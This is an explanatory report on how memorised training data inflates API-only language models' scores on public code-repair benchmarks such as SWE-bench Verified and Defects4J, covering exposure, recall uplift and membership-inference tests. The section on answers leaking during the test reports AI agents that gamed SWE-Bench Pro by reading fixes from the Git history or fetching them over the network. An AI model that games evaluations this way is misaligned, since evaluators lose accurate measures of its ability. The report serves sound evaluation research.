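# Memorised training data in evaluations of API-only language models on public code benchmarks

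## How repair benchmarks work, and why a remembered fix counts as a repair

A program repair benchmark is a collection of software bugs that researchers use to measure how well an automatic system fixes code. Its makers take each bug from the history of a real project, keep the code as it stood before the fix, and grade the system's repair with the project's own tests. The popular benchmarks draw on open-source projects, where the bug report, the discussion and the fix have often been public for years before the bug becomes a benchmark task. Most systems tested now are large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of public text and code. A model's training data may therefore include the fix for a task, and an outsider who can only send the model questions and read its replies has no direct way to check.

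### One task, from bug report to verdict

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark of this kind, from issues and pull requests on GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. An issue is a public report of a bug or a request for a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it.

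The task django-11099 comes from the Python web framework Django, which checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The brackets list the permitted characters, and `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the name. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that `$` in Python also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django accepted usernames that ended with a line break. Grosse suggested `\A` and `\Z` instead, which match only at the true start and end.

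For this task, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It has to return a patch, a file that specifies which lines of code to change and how. The reference answer is the fix that Django's programmers merged, called the developer patch (many papers write "gold patch"). It changes two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z` in the validators for ASCII and Unicode names. The contributor who prepared it left `^` alone after finding that it behaves the same as `\A` here.

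The evaluator then applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the unfixed code and pass once the bug is fixed. For this bug, such a test runs the validator on a username that ends in a line break and checks that it is rejected. Django's *test_validators.py* still contains that case for both validators in version 6.0.3. Regression tests pass before the fix and must still pass after it, which guards against repairs that break something else. An example would be a check in the same file that a seven-character password is too short, which is unrelated to usernames.

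The tests check how the patched code behaves, and nobody compares the model's patch with the developer's. Grosse's version with `\A` would therefore pass too, although it differs from the merged one. A patch that produces the wrong behaviour can fail even if it changes the right code. On a task from the documentation generator Sphinx, a model fine-tuned by Jimenez and colleagues edited the right function but made it act as though a certain setting were always on, and the patch failed a test with the setting off.

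The resolve rate is the share of benchmark tasks for which the model's patch passes all the tests. It measures the model together with its scaffold, the program that supplies context, runs tools and collects the patch. (A model that uses a scaffold to run commands and read the results is usually called an agent.) The same model can have very different resolve rates with different scaffolds. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives GPT-4's results on a 300-task subset, SWE-bench Lite, as 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

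A patch that passes the tests is called plausible, but it is correct only if it also does what the maintainers wanted from the fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset, in which a flaw in the validation let through wrong patches, on average 7.8% of the plausible ones. Running more tests does not fully solve the problem. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found incorrect patches even among those that passed every developer test, and many more whose correctness nobody could settle because the issue was too vague.

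Reviewing patches by hand deals with that problem but not with memorisation. If a model reproduces the developer's patch from its training data, even the strictest reviewer will accept it, because it is the reference answer.

### The datasets

For the original SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They ran those tests before and after each fix, and kept only candidates that installed and ran properly and had at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning one that failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long, the average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average developer patch adds or removes about 33 lines. A typical task has around 51 regression tests. The best model in the original experiments,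 Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

Every task in a benchmark built this way starts from a merged fix, so its answer was public before the task existed.

SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the benchmark's creators. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers per task, and dropped any task in which at least one of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. In one rejected task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning in the exact words that scikit-learn's developers had settled on while discussing the pull request. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for a model that had only the issue and the code. A model that had seen the merged change in training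 might remember the wording, so a pass on a task like this is some evidence of recall.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the best published score on the benchmark at 80.9% by early 2026 and announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) found that nearly half of the tasks come from Django alone and more than 80% from five projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

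Defects4J is older and covers Java. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) introduced it as a database of 357 real bugs from five programs for research on software testing, and program repair researchers adopted it too. Version 3.0.1 has 854 active bugs from 17 projects. Each has a filed issue, a fix made in a single commit (one recorded change to the code) and at least one triggering test, which serves the same purpose as a fail-to-pass test. The maintainers remove unrelated edits from each fix by hand. The dataset also includes the fixed code. For the first bug in the Lang project, the same command fetches either the buggy version, labelled 1b, or the fixed version, labelled 1f. Publications refer to the bugs by these stable numbers.

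### Training data and API access

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. For models that write code, public repositories are an important part of the collection. A model's training cutoff is the latest date its training data covers.

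A fix made before the cutoff can enter the training data in several ways. The pull request records it as a change, every later copy of the repaired file contains it, and release notes and discussions may describe it. Brand and Denain think it safe to assume that all current and future models have trained on the SWE-bench projects, their later changes and even the issues themselves, and they point to open datasets of GitHub issues and pull requests that anyone can download. This is still an assumption for any particular model and fix, though a very reasonable one.

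Checking whether a fix was in a model's training data would take access that outsiders rarely have. They can query an API-only model through an application programming interface (API), here a service that accepts text over the internet and returns the model's reply, but they cannot inspect its weights or training data. Downloadable weights make more experiments possible, but they don't come with a list of the training data.

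An API user may not know which model is answering, because the model behind a product name may change. A model snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. Jimenez and colleagues recorded the snapshot they tested, gpt-4-32k-0613, rather than just "GPT-4", which doesn't identify a snapshot.

### Exposure, memorisation and ability

Exposure, which much of the literature calls contamination, means that a task, its fix or discussion of the task appears in a model's training data. Memorisation means that the model has retained specific training content that it can reproduce or use. Exposure makes memorisation possible but does not prove it. A two-line change that appears once among billions of lines of training data can leave nothing that the model can reproduce or use.

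A model can also retain something less than the full text. OpenAI compares exposed models to students who have seen an exam and its answers in advance, and who may not memorise the answers but will do better than students who never saw them. In this report, recall uplift means the rise in the chance of solving a task that comes from exposure to it. If a model would solve a task in four runs out of ten without exposure and in seven out of ten with it, the recall uplift is 30 percentage points. Outsiders can't observe both rates for the same model, because it was either exposed to the task or not.

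Ability is harder to define, because a model's skill comes from training too. A workable test is whether the knowledge would help with a bug whose fix nobody has published. Knowing that `\Z` doesn't allow a trailing line break is knowledge of Python that is useful in any project, whereas knowing that Django's maintainers put `\Z` into two username validators is knowledge of one fix. Familiarity with Django's layout and conventions falls somewhere in between, since it helps with future Django bugs but much less with a company's private code.

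Suppose one model reads the Django issue and works out the fix, while another recognises the issue and reproduces the fix it saw in training. The two patches are identical, so both pass the tests and each model is credited with resolving the task. Memorisation is therefore a confound, meaning a second cause that raises the resolve rate just as repair ability does, so the resolve rate alone cannot separate the two. A resolve rate of 60% on 500 tasks could come from 300 fixes the model worked out, or from 200 it worked out and 100 it remembered, and those two models would perform very differently on private code.

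A single patch can also combine memory and reasoning. A model might remember only which file the developers changed and work out the rest, and even that partial memory would help. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the developer patch edits, instead of files picked by a keyword search, its resolve rate rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. Cutting those files down to the edited lines and their surroundings raised it to 5.9%. The researchers supplied these hints themselves, so the experiment measures how much it helps to know where to look, but not how often a model remembers the location.

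A benchmark score doesn't distinguish a remembered fix from one the model worked out, so evaluators who want to separate the two often change the tasks. They may report results on a clean subset, which excludes tasks they suspect the model has seen or memorised. They may use post-cutoff tasks, whose issue and fix first appeared after the model's training cutoff. They may also use transformed tasks, which are old tasks rewritten with new names, layout or wording but with the same bug and program behaviour.

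### Answers that leak without any training

A model can also obtain a fix during the test itself. The literature sometimes calls both this and training exposure "leakage", but they are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ.

Sometimes the issue already contains the solution. *SWE-Bench+* (2024), by Aleithan and colleagues, examined 251 patches that GPT-4 had written in the SWE-agent scaffold and that had passed the original SWE-bench tests. In the October 2024 version of the paper, 82 of them (32.67%) were for tasks where the issue report or its comments gave the solution outright, and another 31.08% passed only because the tests were weak. Removing both groups cuts the resolve rate by more than half, from 12.47% to 3.97% according to the abstract or 5.49% according to the body. The difference seems to come from how 35 other passes are counted, since 12.47% of 2,294 tasks is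 286 passes, 35 more than the 251 patches examined. Counting those 35 as failures gives 3.97%, and counting them as successes gives 5.49%.

Not everyone agrees that it is a flaw for an issue to contain the solution. Brand and Denain reject the word "leak" for this because real bug reports often suggest a fix, and many projects ask for one in their templates. Grosse's report on Django supports their view, since it is an ordinary, helpful bug report that contains nearly the whole developer patch. A model that copies the suggested fix does what a maintainer might do, but it shows little skill at diagnosis and needs no memory of Django's history. Such tasks make memorisation harder to study, because a patch that matches the merged one may only show that the model read the issue.

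The fix can also be in the test environment. These projects track changes with a program called Git, which stores every version of the code, and restoring the files to the date of the bug does not delete the later versions. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve reported in May 2026 that agents had passed tasks in a newer benchmark, Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, by reading the fix in the version history supplied with the task. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for Verified, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

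*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the same behaviour, and also agents that searched for the repaired code over the network. The Center hid the real history until grading, gave the agent a fresh repository with a single commit, and blocked GitHub's addresses. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar setup, with all history later than the issue deleted and no network access. An evaluator can take these measures without the model provider's help, but they don't remove a fix that the model already holds in its weights. The Center warns that its measures may not be complete, since more capable models may find other ways to game the evaluation.

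## How exposure to a fix raises the score

A memorised fix raises a model's resolve rate only when it lets the model solve a task it would otherwise have failed. The total effect depends on how many tasks the model has seen and how much exposure helps with each.

### The score as a sum

Let S be the resolve rate, g the resolve rate the model would have without exposure to any of the tasks, e the exposed share of the tasks, and u the average recall uplift on those exposed tasks. Then

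S = g + e·u

To see why, add up the tasks one at a time. Every task contributes the chance that the model solves it without exposure, every exposed task contributes its own uplift on top, and dividing by the number of tasks gives the two terms. (A single run scatters around this value, because models don't give the same answer every time.)

If g is 0.40, e is 0.65 and u is 0.20, the score is 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.53. On a 500-task benchmark, the model would solve 200 tasks anyway and another 65 because it had seen them, so about a quarter of its passes would come from exposure. The values of g and u are invented, but e is realistic, since *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) flagged 326 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as probable training data for the Claude 4 models.

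An evaluator sees only the 0.53. With e still at 0.65, that score could come from g = 0.53 and no uplift, from g = 0.205 and an uplift of 0.50, or from g = 0 and an uplift of about 0.82. Knowing e exactly would not determine g, since e is the same in all three cases. A small e does limit how low g can be, because uplift can't exceed 1 and g is therefore at least S − e. If only 5% of the tasks were exposed and the score was 0.53, g would be at least 0.48.

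The difference between the resolve rate on exposed tasks and the rate on the rest equals the uplift, u, plus the effect of any existing difference in difficulty between the two groups. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, could compare the two rates directly because they studied StarCoder, a code model with public training data. On the programming exercises in APPS, the 7-billion-parameter version solved, at the first attempt, 4.4% of the problems found in its training data and 0.9% of the others. Some of that gap may be due to difficulty, because Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a different model's training data and found that easier problems from the contest site CodeForces were more likely to have a close equivalent there.

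### Reproducing the patch

Exposure to a fix raises the score most directly when the model reproduces the developer patch, or enough of it to pass the tests. Recall is usually less complete. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gives models only a task's identifier and a few pieces of its issue, and sorts what they recall into affected files or symbols, the core logic of the fix, and concrete lines from the patch or tests. Any of these could help an agent that can also read the code.

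*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested eight models for word-for-word recall. The researchers gave each model the lines of code just before each change in the developer patch, without the issue, and asked it to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini, the lowest scorer, did so in 11.7%. These figures probably include some good guesses, since a changed block can be a single predictable line. The researchers didn't run the same test on unseen code for comparison.

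Their other experiment has such a comparison. They deleted the functions that the patch modifies and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the output (a token is a word or a piece of one) also appear in the developers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on more recent tasks from the same projects. Any two correct versions of a function share some text, so the gap is more informative than either number alone.

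Recalling part of a patch doesn't guarantee a pass. *SaltBench* (2026) describes an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 that, on two tasks, wrote lines of the developer patch into its own edits before it had read anything that could have shown them. The agent resolved neither task, so the recall didn't raise its score.

### Knowing which file to edit

Even if a model remembers only where the developers made their change, it can skip much of the search through the repository. Liang and colleagues tested this by giving ten models the project's name and the issue, but no code or list of files, and asking for the path of a file that needed editing. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. On seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and pandas, they reported a best result of 53%. About a quarter of the issues in both groups contain a file path or import statement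 that reveals the answer, but the gap persisted when the researchers excluded those issues.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) uses a harder test, in which the model must name every file that the fix changes. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 did this for 63–65% of SWE-Bench Verified tasks. They succeeded on only 12% of tasks from BeetleBox, another collection of bugs from open-source projects, and 8–19% of tasks from SWE-rebench, which keeps adding newer issues.

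I wouldn't attribute the whole gap to memorisation. Identifying every file in a fix is much harder when the fix touches more files, and the researchers don't compare the number of files per fix across the benchmarks. The older benchmark's advantage disappeared on an easier test, in which they supplied a list of the repository's files and asked for at least one correct file. Claude 3.5 succeeded on 84% of Verified tasks and 87% of the SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025.

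Models stronger than Claude 2 also fail because they don't find the code that needs changing. Wu and colleagues examined 30 Verified tasks that ten leading systems all failed, even though the patches were probably in the training data. In 16 of them, the systems looked for the bug in the wrong place. One of these tasks needs a one-line change to the function `_get_timezone_name`, but the model edited `_prepare_tzname_delta` instead.

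### Names that only the hidden tests require

Recall helps a model most on tasks it can hardly pass otherwise. In its February 2026 audit of Verified, OpenAI looked for such tasks among the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found material flaws in the tests or issue descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%), which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

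In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, the task pylint-4551 is to make the diagram tool in a Python code checker read type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. The developers put part of their solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, but the tests import it, so a patch that does the same work under another name fails with an import error before any test checks its behaviour.

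In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. For example, the developer patch for sympy-18199, a task from a symbolic mathematics library, fixed three issues, but the task description contains only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

A model without exposure has almost no chance of passing these tasks unless it guesses correctly, for example by choosing `get_annotation` as the name of a function that gets an annotation. A model exposed to the merged change may reproduce the required name or extra behaviour, so exposure can raise the chance of passing from near 0 to nearly 1. Flawed tests therefore disadvantage models that haven't memorised the fix, rather than all models equally.

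OpenAI noticed this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, where the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code in front of it might predate the change. The parameter was added in Django 4.1, but the model could not have learned that from the repository because the release was still in development.

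That knowledge helped, whether it came from the patch or from Django's release notes. If all 31 passes depended on recall, they would account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. OpenAI published the reasoning for only this pass, so recall's true contribution could be much smaller.

The audit covers only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to Verified as a whole. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model without recall failed all of them and solved everything else, it would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published result at the time (80.9%). As scores approach 83.6%, further gains have to come increasingly from guesses or exposure to the fixes.

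OpenAI also prompted models from three companies for remembered patches, and each could reproduce details of some tasks. OpenAI concluded that improvements on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, stopped reporting scores on it, and recommended that other developers stop too. The evidence suggests that exposure raises some scores, but it doesn't include an estimate of e·u for any model, so nobody can use it to correct an old score.

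### Familiarity with the repository

A model may know a project well without remembering anything about a particular bug. To separate knowledge of a project from memory of individual tasks, Liang and colleagues compare old tasks with newer ones from the same projects, and both with tasks from other projects.

Liang and colleagues' rewriting experiment points mostly to memory of particular tasks. Claude 4 Opus's overlap with the developers' code fell from 34.9% on Verified to 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks and 18.2% on the newer ones, close to its results on code from elsewhere. If the high overlap on Verified came from general familiarity with Django and the other repositories, overlap on the newer tasks should have been higher. The file-naming results are harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop on outside projects to the model's familiarity with the twelve SWE-bench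 repositories, but some projects may have more predictable file names.

Under the definitions used here, familiarity is part of g because it doesn't come from exposure to the task. Removing every exposed task would leave this advantage in place, so even a clean measurement of g on Django overestimates g on a company's private code.

### Near-duplicates of a task

Training data can also contain the substance of a benchmark task in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark item, and they call training on semantic duplicates soft contamination. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The researchers found a training document with a function that does the same job using different variable names and a different algorithm,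 so a search for matching text would miss it.

Researchers searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their training data, and all of the data from its later training stages. They found at least one semantic duplicate of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the CodeForces problems. Developers commonly filter benchmark items out of their training data, but none of the standard filters the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

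Olmo 3 was trained further on one half of MBPP and tested on both halves to measure the effect on its scores. The original model scored 46.4%.

| Extra training on half of MBPP | Score on that half | Score on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Exact copies raised scores by 16.6 percentage points on the copied problems and had little effect on the rest. Semantic duplicates raised scores by 8.7 points on the duplicated problems and by 7.2 points on the other half. These figures are not clean measurements of u, because Olmo 3 had already been trained on semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem.

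The formula assigns exposure a benefit only on the exposed tasks, so the gain on the other half is hard to fit into it. If near-duplicates count as exposure, e can approach 1, leaving hardly any clean tasks for comparison. If they don't count, their benefit is included in g. Some of that benefit may be real skill, because the semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a separate set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%. But on the reasoning benchmark MuSR, scores rose by about 20 points on both halves while scores on a related benchmark stayed flat. The researchers call this shallow generalization, though they acknowledge that Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related benchmark throughout, which makes it a weak control.

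Spiesberger and colleagues didn't test repair benchmarks. In such a benchmark, a near-duplicate might be the same fix copied into an older release, or another project's correction of the same `$` mistake in its own username check. There is no sharp line between soft contamination and learning about `\Z` from the other project.

### What an open corpus contains

Nobody outside the large AI companies can measure e in their training data, but researchers can measure it in a public substitute, usually The Stack v2. This is a huge open collection of code assembled to train code models (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). Wu and colleagues checked six repair benchmarks against it.

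| Benchmark | Language | Tasks | Patches present | Repositories present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 500 | 78.9% | 100% |
| BugsInPy | Python | 500 | 67.0% | 100% |
| BugSwarm | Python | 170 | 77.0% | 85.2% |
| Multi-SWE-bench (Java part) | Java | 128 | 62.4% | 100% |
| Defects4J | Java | 835 | 71.8% | 100% |
| GrowingBugs | Java | 1,839 | 78.0% | 97.8% |

The patches are in the corpus because Lozhkov and colleagues took the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch from an archive dated September 2023. By then, most of the fixes had been merged and were still in place. The files therefore contain the repaired code, with nothing to mark where the bug was. The corpus also includes issues and merged pull requests, but the researchers kept only 100 pull requests from any repository with more than 1,000, so most fixes from a large project appear only as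 finished code. Finished code alone seems less helpful to a model than an issue paired with its patch, although I know of no measurement of the difference for repair tasks.

A contamination rate is hard to interpret without knowing how overlap was defined. Zhou and colleagues searched StarCoder's training data, which came from the first version of The Stack, for near-duplicates of whole benchmark items. They found them for 10.6% of Verified and 0.41% of Defects4J, compared with 78.9% and 71.8% in the table. The corpora differ, but the definition probably matters more. In the table, a three-line fix inside a thousand-line file counts as a patch that is present, even though the file as a whole may look nothing like the benchmark item.

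The overlap figures show that an ordinary way of collecting public code picks up most of the fixes. A developer with a closed corpus who collected code in a similar way after September 2023 would have most of them too, unless a later step removed them. This is enough reason to assume exposure by default for these benchmarks.

This evidence isn't enough to estimate e for a particular model. Wu and colleagues point out that closed corpora may leave out even popular repositories because of licensing or other policies. A closed corpus may also contain material that The Stack v2 lacks, such as complete commit histories, every pull request, or the code under copyleft licences that Lozhkov and colleagues excluded. Such licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Benchmarks may also remain in the data after a developer tries to filter them out. Spiesberger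 and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in one of the Olmo team's training datasets, even though the team had filtered its data.

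## What an API hides from the evaluator

The most direct way to find out whether a model was trained on a fix is to search its training data. A less direct way, which doesn't require the data, is to measure how much probability the model assigns to the fix. An API normally permits neither, and it also leaves the evaluator unsure when the training data ends and what the later stages of training added.

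### What a direct check needs

Developers of closed models describe their training data only in general terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, lists material from the public web, datasets of both public and private origin, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. An evaluator can't tell from this list whether the data includes Django's repository, let alone the version with a particular fix. Synthetic data adds to the uncertainty, because a model that has memorised a fix could reproduce it in text that a later model trains on.

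The less direct check needs token probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so an evaluator who can read these probabilities can feed in the developer patch and see how much probability the model gives it, even if the model would never write it unprompted. Wu and colleagues point out that closed models return only text. Some APIs have also reported probabilities for the tokens the model itself writes, but these are a poor substitute because they measure the model's confidence in its own answer, which may look nothing like the developer patch. *LNE-Blocking* (2025) gives formulas for two standard scores computed from these probabilities.

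Some developers don't publish a training cutoff either. When Wu and colleagues analysed 159 leaderboard submissions, they assumed that any missing cutoff fell three months before the model's release. An error of a few months hardly matters for SWE-bench Verified, because most of its fixes predate 2023 and nearly all the leading models have cutoffs in 2024 or later. On a benchmark of recent bugs, the same error could misclassify many tasks as before or after the cutoff. A published cutoff can also mislead if the developer stopped collecting code some weeks earlier, because fixes merged in between would be counted as possible training data although the model was never trained on them.

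The last unknown is the training that follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from the main collection of text. Anthropic reports "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" for Mythos Preview but doesn't list the material. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, notes that contamination can also occur after pretraining. Zhou and colleagues warn in particular that benchmark items can slip into instruction-tuning datasets, which are collections of example requests and answers, often written by stronger models. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning also makes models forget some of their pretraining data. Even a complete list of the pretraining files would therefore not show what the finished model retains.

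### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The tester reads the probability that the model assigned to each token in the text, given the tokens before it. The tester combines these probabilities into a score and compares it with a threshold. Wu and colleagues tried four common scores, and for all of them a lower value suggests membership.

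The simplest is the loss, also known as the average negative log-likelihood:

L(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ)

If a model assigns a probability near 1 to every token in a text, its loss L(x) on that text is near zero. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L(x) and ranks texts in the same order.

Repetitive code has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it. The zlib score corrects for this with an ordinary compression program:

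Z(x) = L(x) / z(x)

Here z(x) is the size of the text in bytes after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so its loss is divided by a small number and the score goes back up.

Min-K% looks only at the tokens that the model found most surprising. If E is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, then

M(x) = −(1/|E|) · Σ log p(xᵢ), summed over the tokens in E

The reasoning is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens the model did not expect, and a familiar one contains fewer.

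The reference score compares the model with a second one, preferably one that has not seen the text:

R(x) = L(x) for the target model − L(x) for the reference model

If both models find the text easy, it is probably just easy text. If only the target does, exposure is a more likely explanation.

Suppose a line of code has five tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is 0.69. With K set to 20, E contains only the last token, so Min-K% is 2.30. If a reference model has a loss of 1.20 on the same line, the reference score is −0.51.

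Researchers usually evaluate these scores by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen text from the training data as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen text from outside it. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

### Why the scores fail on individual patches

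To measure the accuracy of a membership test, researchers need a model whose training data they can inspect. Wu and colleagues used StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, and assumed that all three had trained on a patch if it appeared in The Stack v2. This assumption is safe only for StarCoder2, because the other two came out in May 2023 and The Stack v2 contains code up to September 2023. The table gives StarCoder2's results on SWE-bench Verified.

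| Score | AUC for whole repositories | AUC for individual patches |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.765 | 0.465 |
| Zlib | 0.507 | 0.494 |
| Min-K% | 0.807 | 0.514 |
| Reference | 0.961 | 0.449 |

(The patch figure for Min-K% comes from a slightly different run.)

None of the four scores distinguishes patches that were in the corpus from those that weren't. The loss threshold that flagged 88.9% of the patches in the corpus also flagged 85.9% of those outside it. Results for the other models and benchmarks were also mostly close to 0.5, which is chance level.

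A patch usually changes too little of a file to move these scores much. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the fix replaces the value `1` with `right` on a single line, and the scores before and after are almost identical. If a file has 1,000 tokens and the fix lowers the loss on one of them by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.002. The training data also often contains the rest of the file in some other version, so the code around the patch has a low loss with or without the patch.

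Whole repositories are easier to identify as training data, but the figures in the middle column probably make the scores look more accurate than they are. The 12 repositories behind SWE-bench Verified are all well known, while the comparison set is 100 Python repositories created after September 2023. A high AUC could partly reflect the difference between famous old projects and new ones. An evaluator also gains very little from learning that a project as well known as Django was in the training data.

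The weakness extends beyond code. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public dataset, the Pile. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. Duan and colleagues argue that a single text leaves little trace because the models pass over a huge dataset only a few times, and that the boundary between texts in the training data (members) and texts outside it is fuzzy. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes two ways this boundary blurs: a non-member may overlap heavily with text in the training data, and a lightly edited member no longer matches the original.

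Zhou and colleagues had a similar result with benchmark items. They took 1,300 items, half of them confirmed as present in StarCoder's training data, and ranked them by perplexity. Among the items with the lowest perplexity, usually only 40–50% were in the data, no better than the 50% expected from picking at random. The test was hard because the absent items were near misses, which software had flagged as possible duplicates and people had then rejected. But evaluators face the same kind of near misses when a project contains many versions of the same file.

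Stronger tests typically involve training many extra models on similar data to show how a model behaves with and without a given text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this with models of up to 1 billion parameters and more than 20 billion tokens of text. They describe the tests that skip this step as brittle. An outsider can't use the stronger tests on a closed model, because they require similar training data and enormous computing power.

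Token probabilities are more useful for other questions. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an AUC of 99.9% for deciding whether a whole dataset was in the training data. But the method also responds to training on related data, and a result for a whole benchmark doesn't identify which tasks to remove. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) fine-tuned small models on benchmark items and found that perplexity and Min-K% beat a test based only on the models' answers wherever any method did better than chance. Fine-tuning on the items probably leaves a much stronger trace than one appearance in a pretraining corpus.

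An API that hides token probabilities withholds some evidence, but an evaluator who had them still couldn't use them to tell whether the model had been trained on a particular patch. Even a very low loss on the patch would be ambiguous. The model may give a line a high probability because it was trained on that line, or because any good programmer would write it. *TRACER* (2026) notes that methods based on a model's behaviour often struggle to separate contamination from generalisation.

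### What open models and corpora permit

With open models, researchers can combine several kinds of evidence. Ramos and colleagues made an early attempt in 2024, with models that are now old. They searched The Stack for each benchmark's repositories and found 80% of those behind Defects4J in all three versions they checked. Even this simple lookup is uncertain, since Ramos and colleagues found 64.7% of BugsInPy's repositories in version 2, whereas Wu and colleagues found all of them. Forks and renamed projects could explain the difference.

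Ramos and colleagues then fed the repaired files to nine models and measured negative log-likelihood, the loss defined above. They also measured 5-gram accuracy by giving each model the code before several points in each file and checking whether its next five tokens matched the file exactly. For comparison, they ran both tests on GitBug-Java, a newer benchmark designed to avoid leakage, and on files from repositories dating from 2024.

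| Model and measure | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi, loss | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, loss | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| codegen-multi, 5-gram accuracy | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 5-gram accuracy | 51% | 45% | 41% |

There is strong evidence that codegen-multi, a model with a 2022 cutoff, memorised code from Defects4J. Given the first 11 lines of an excerpt from one Defects4J solution, it wrote the next 12 exactly, including the comments. The 48% on new repositories shows how much code a model can predict without having seen it.

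Llama 3.1 is harder to judge. Ramos and colleagues conclude that it shows limited signs of memorisation, and its loss on GitBug-Java is only 1.27 times its loss on Defects4J. But its loss on the new repositories is about 1.9 times its loss on Defects4J, so the conclusion depends on which dataset is used for comparison. The new code may also be less typical of what the model trained on. The 70-billion-parameter version beats the 8-billion one by 7 percentage points in 5-gram accuracy on both Defects4J and GitBug-Java, which looks more like general skill than memory of one benchmark.

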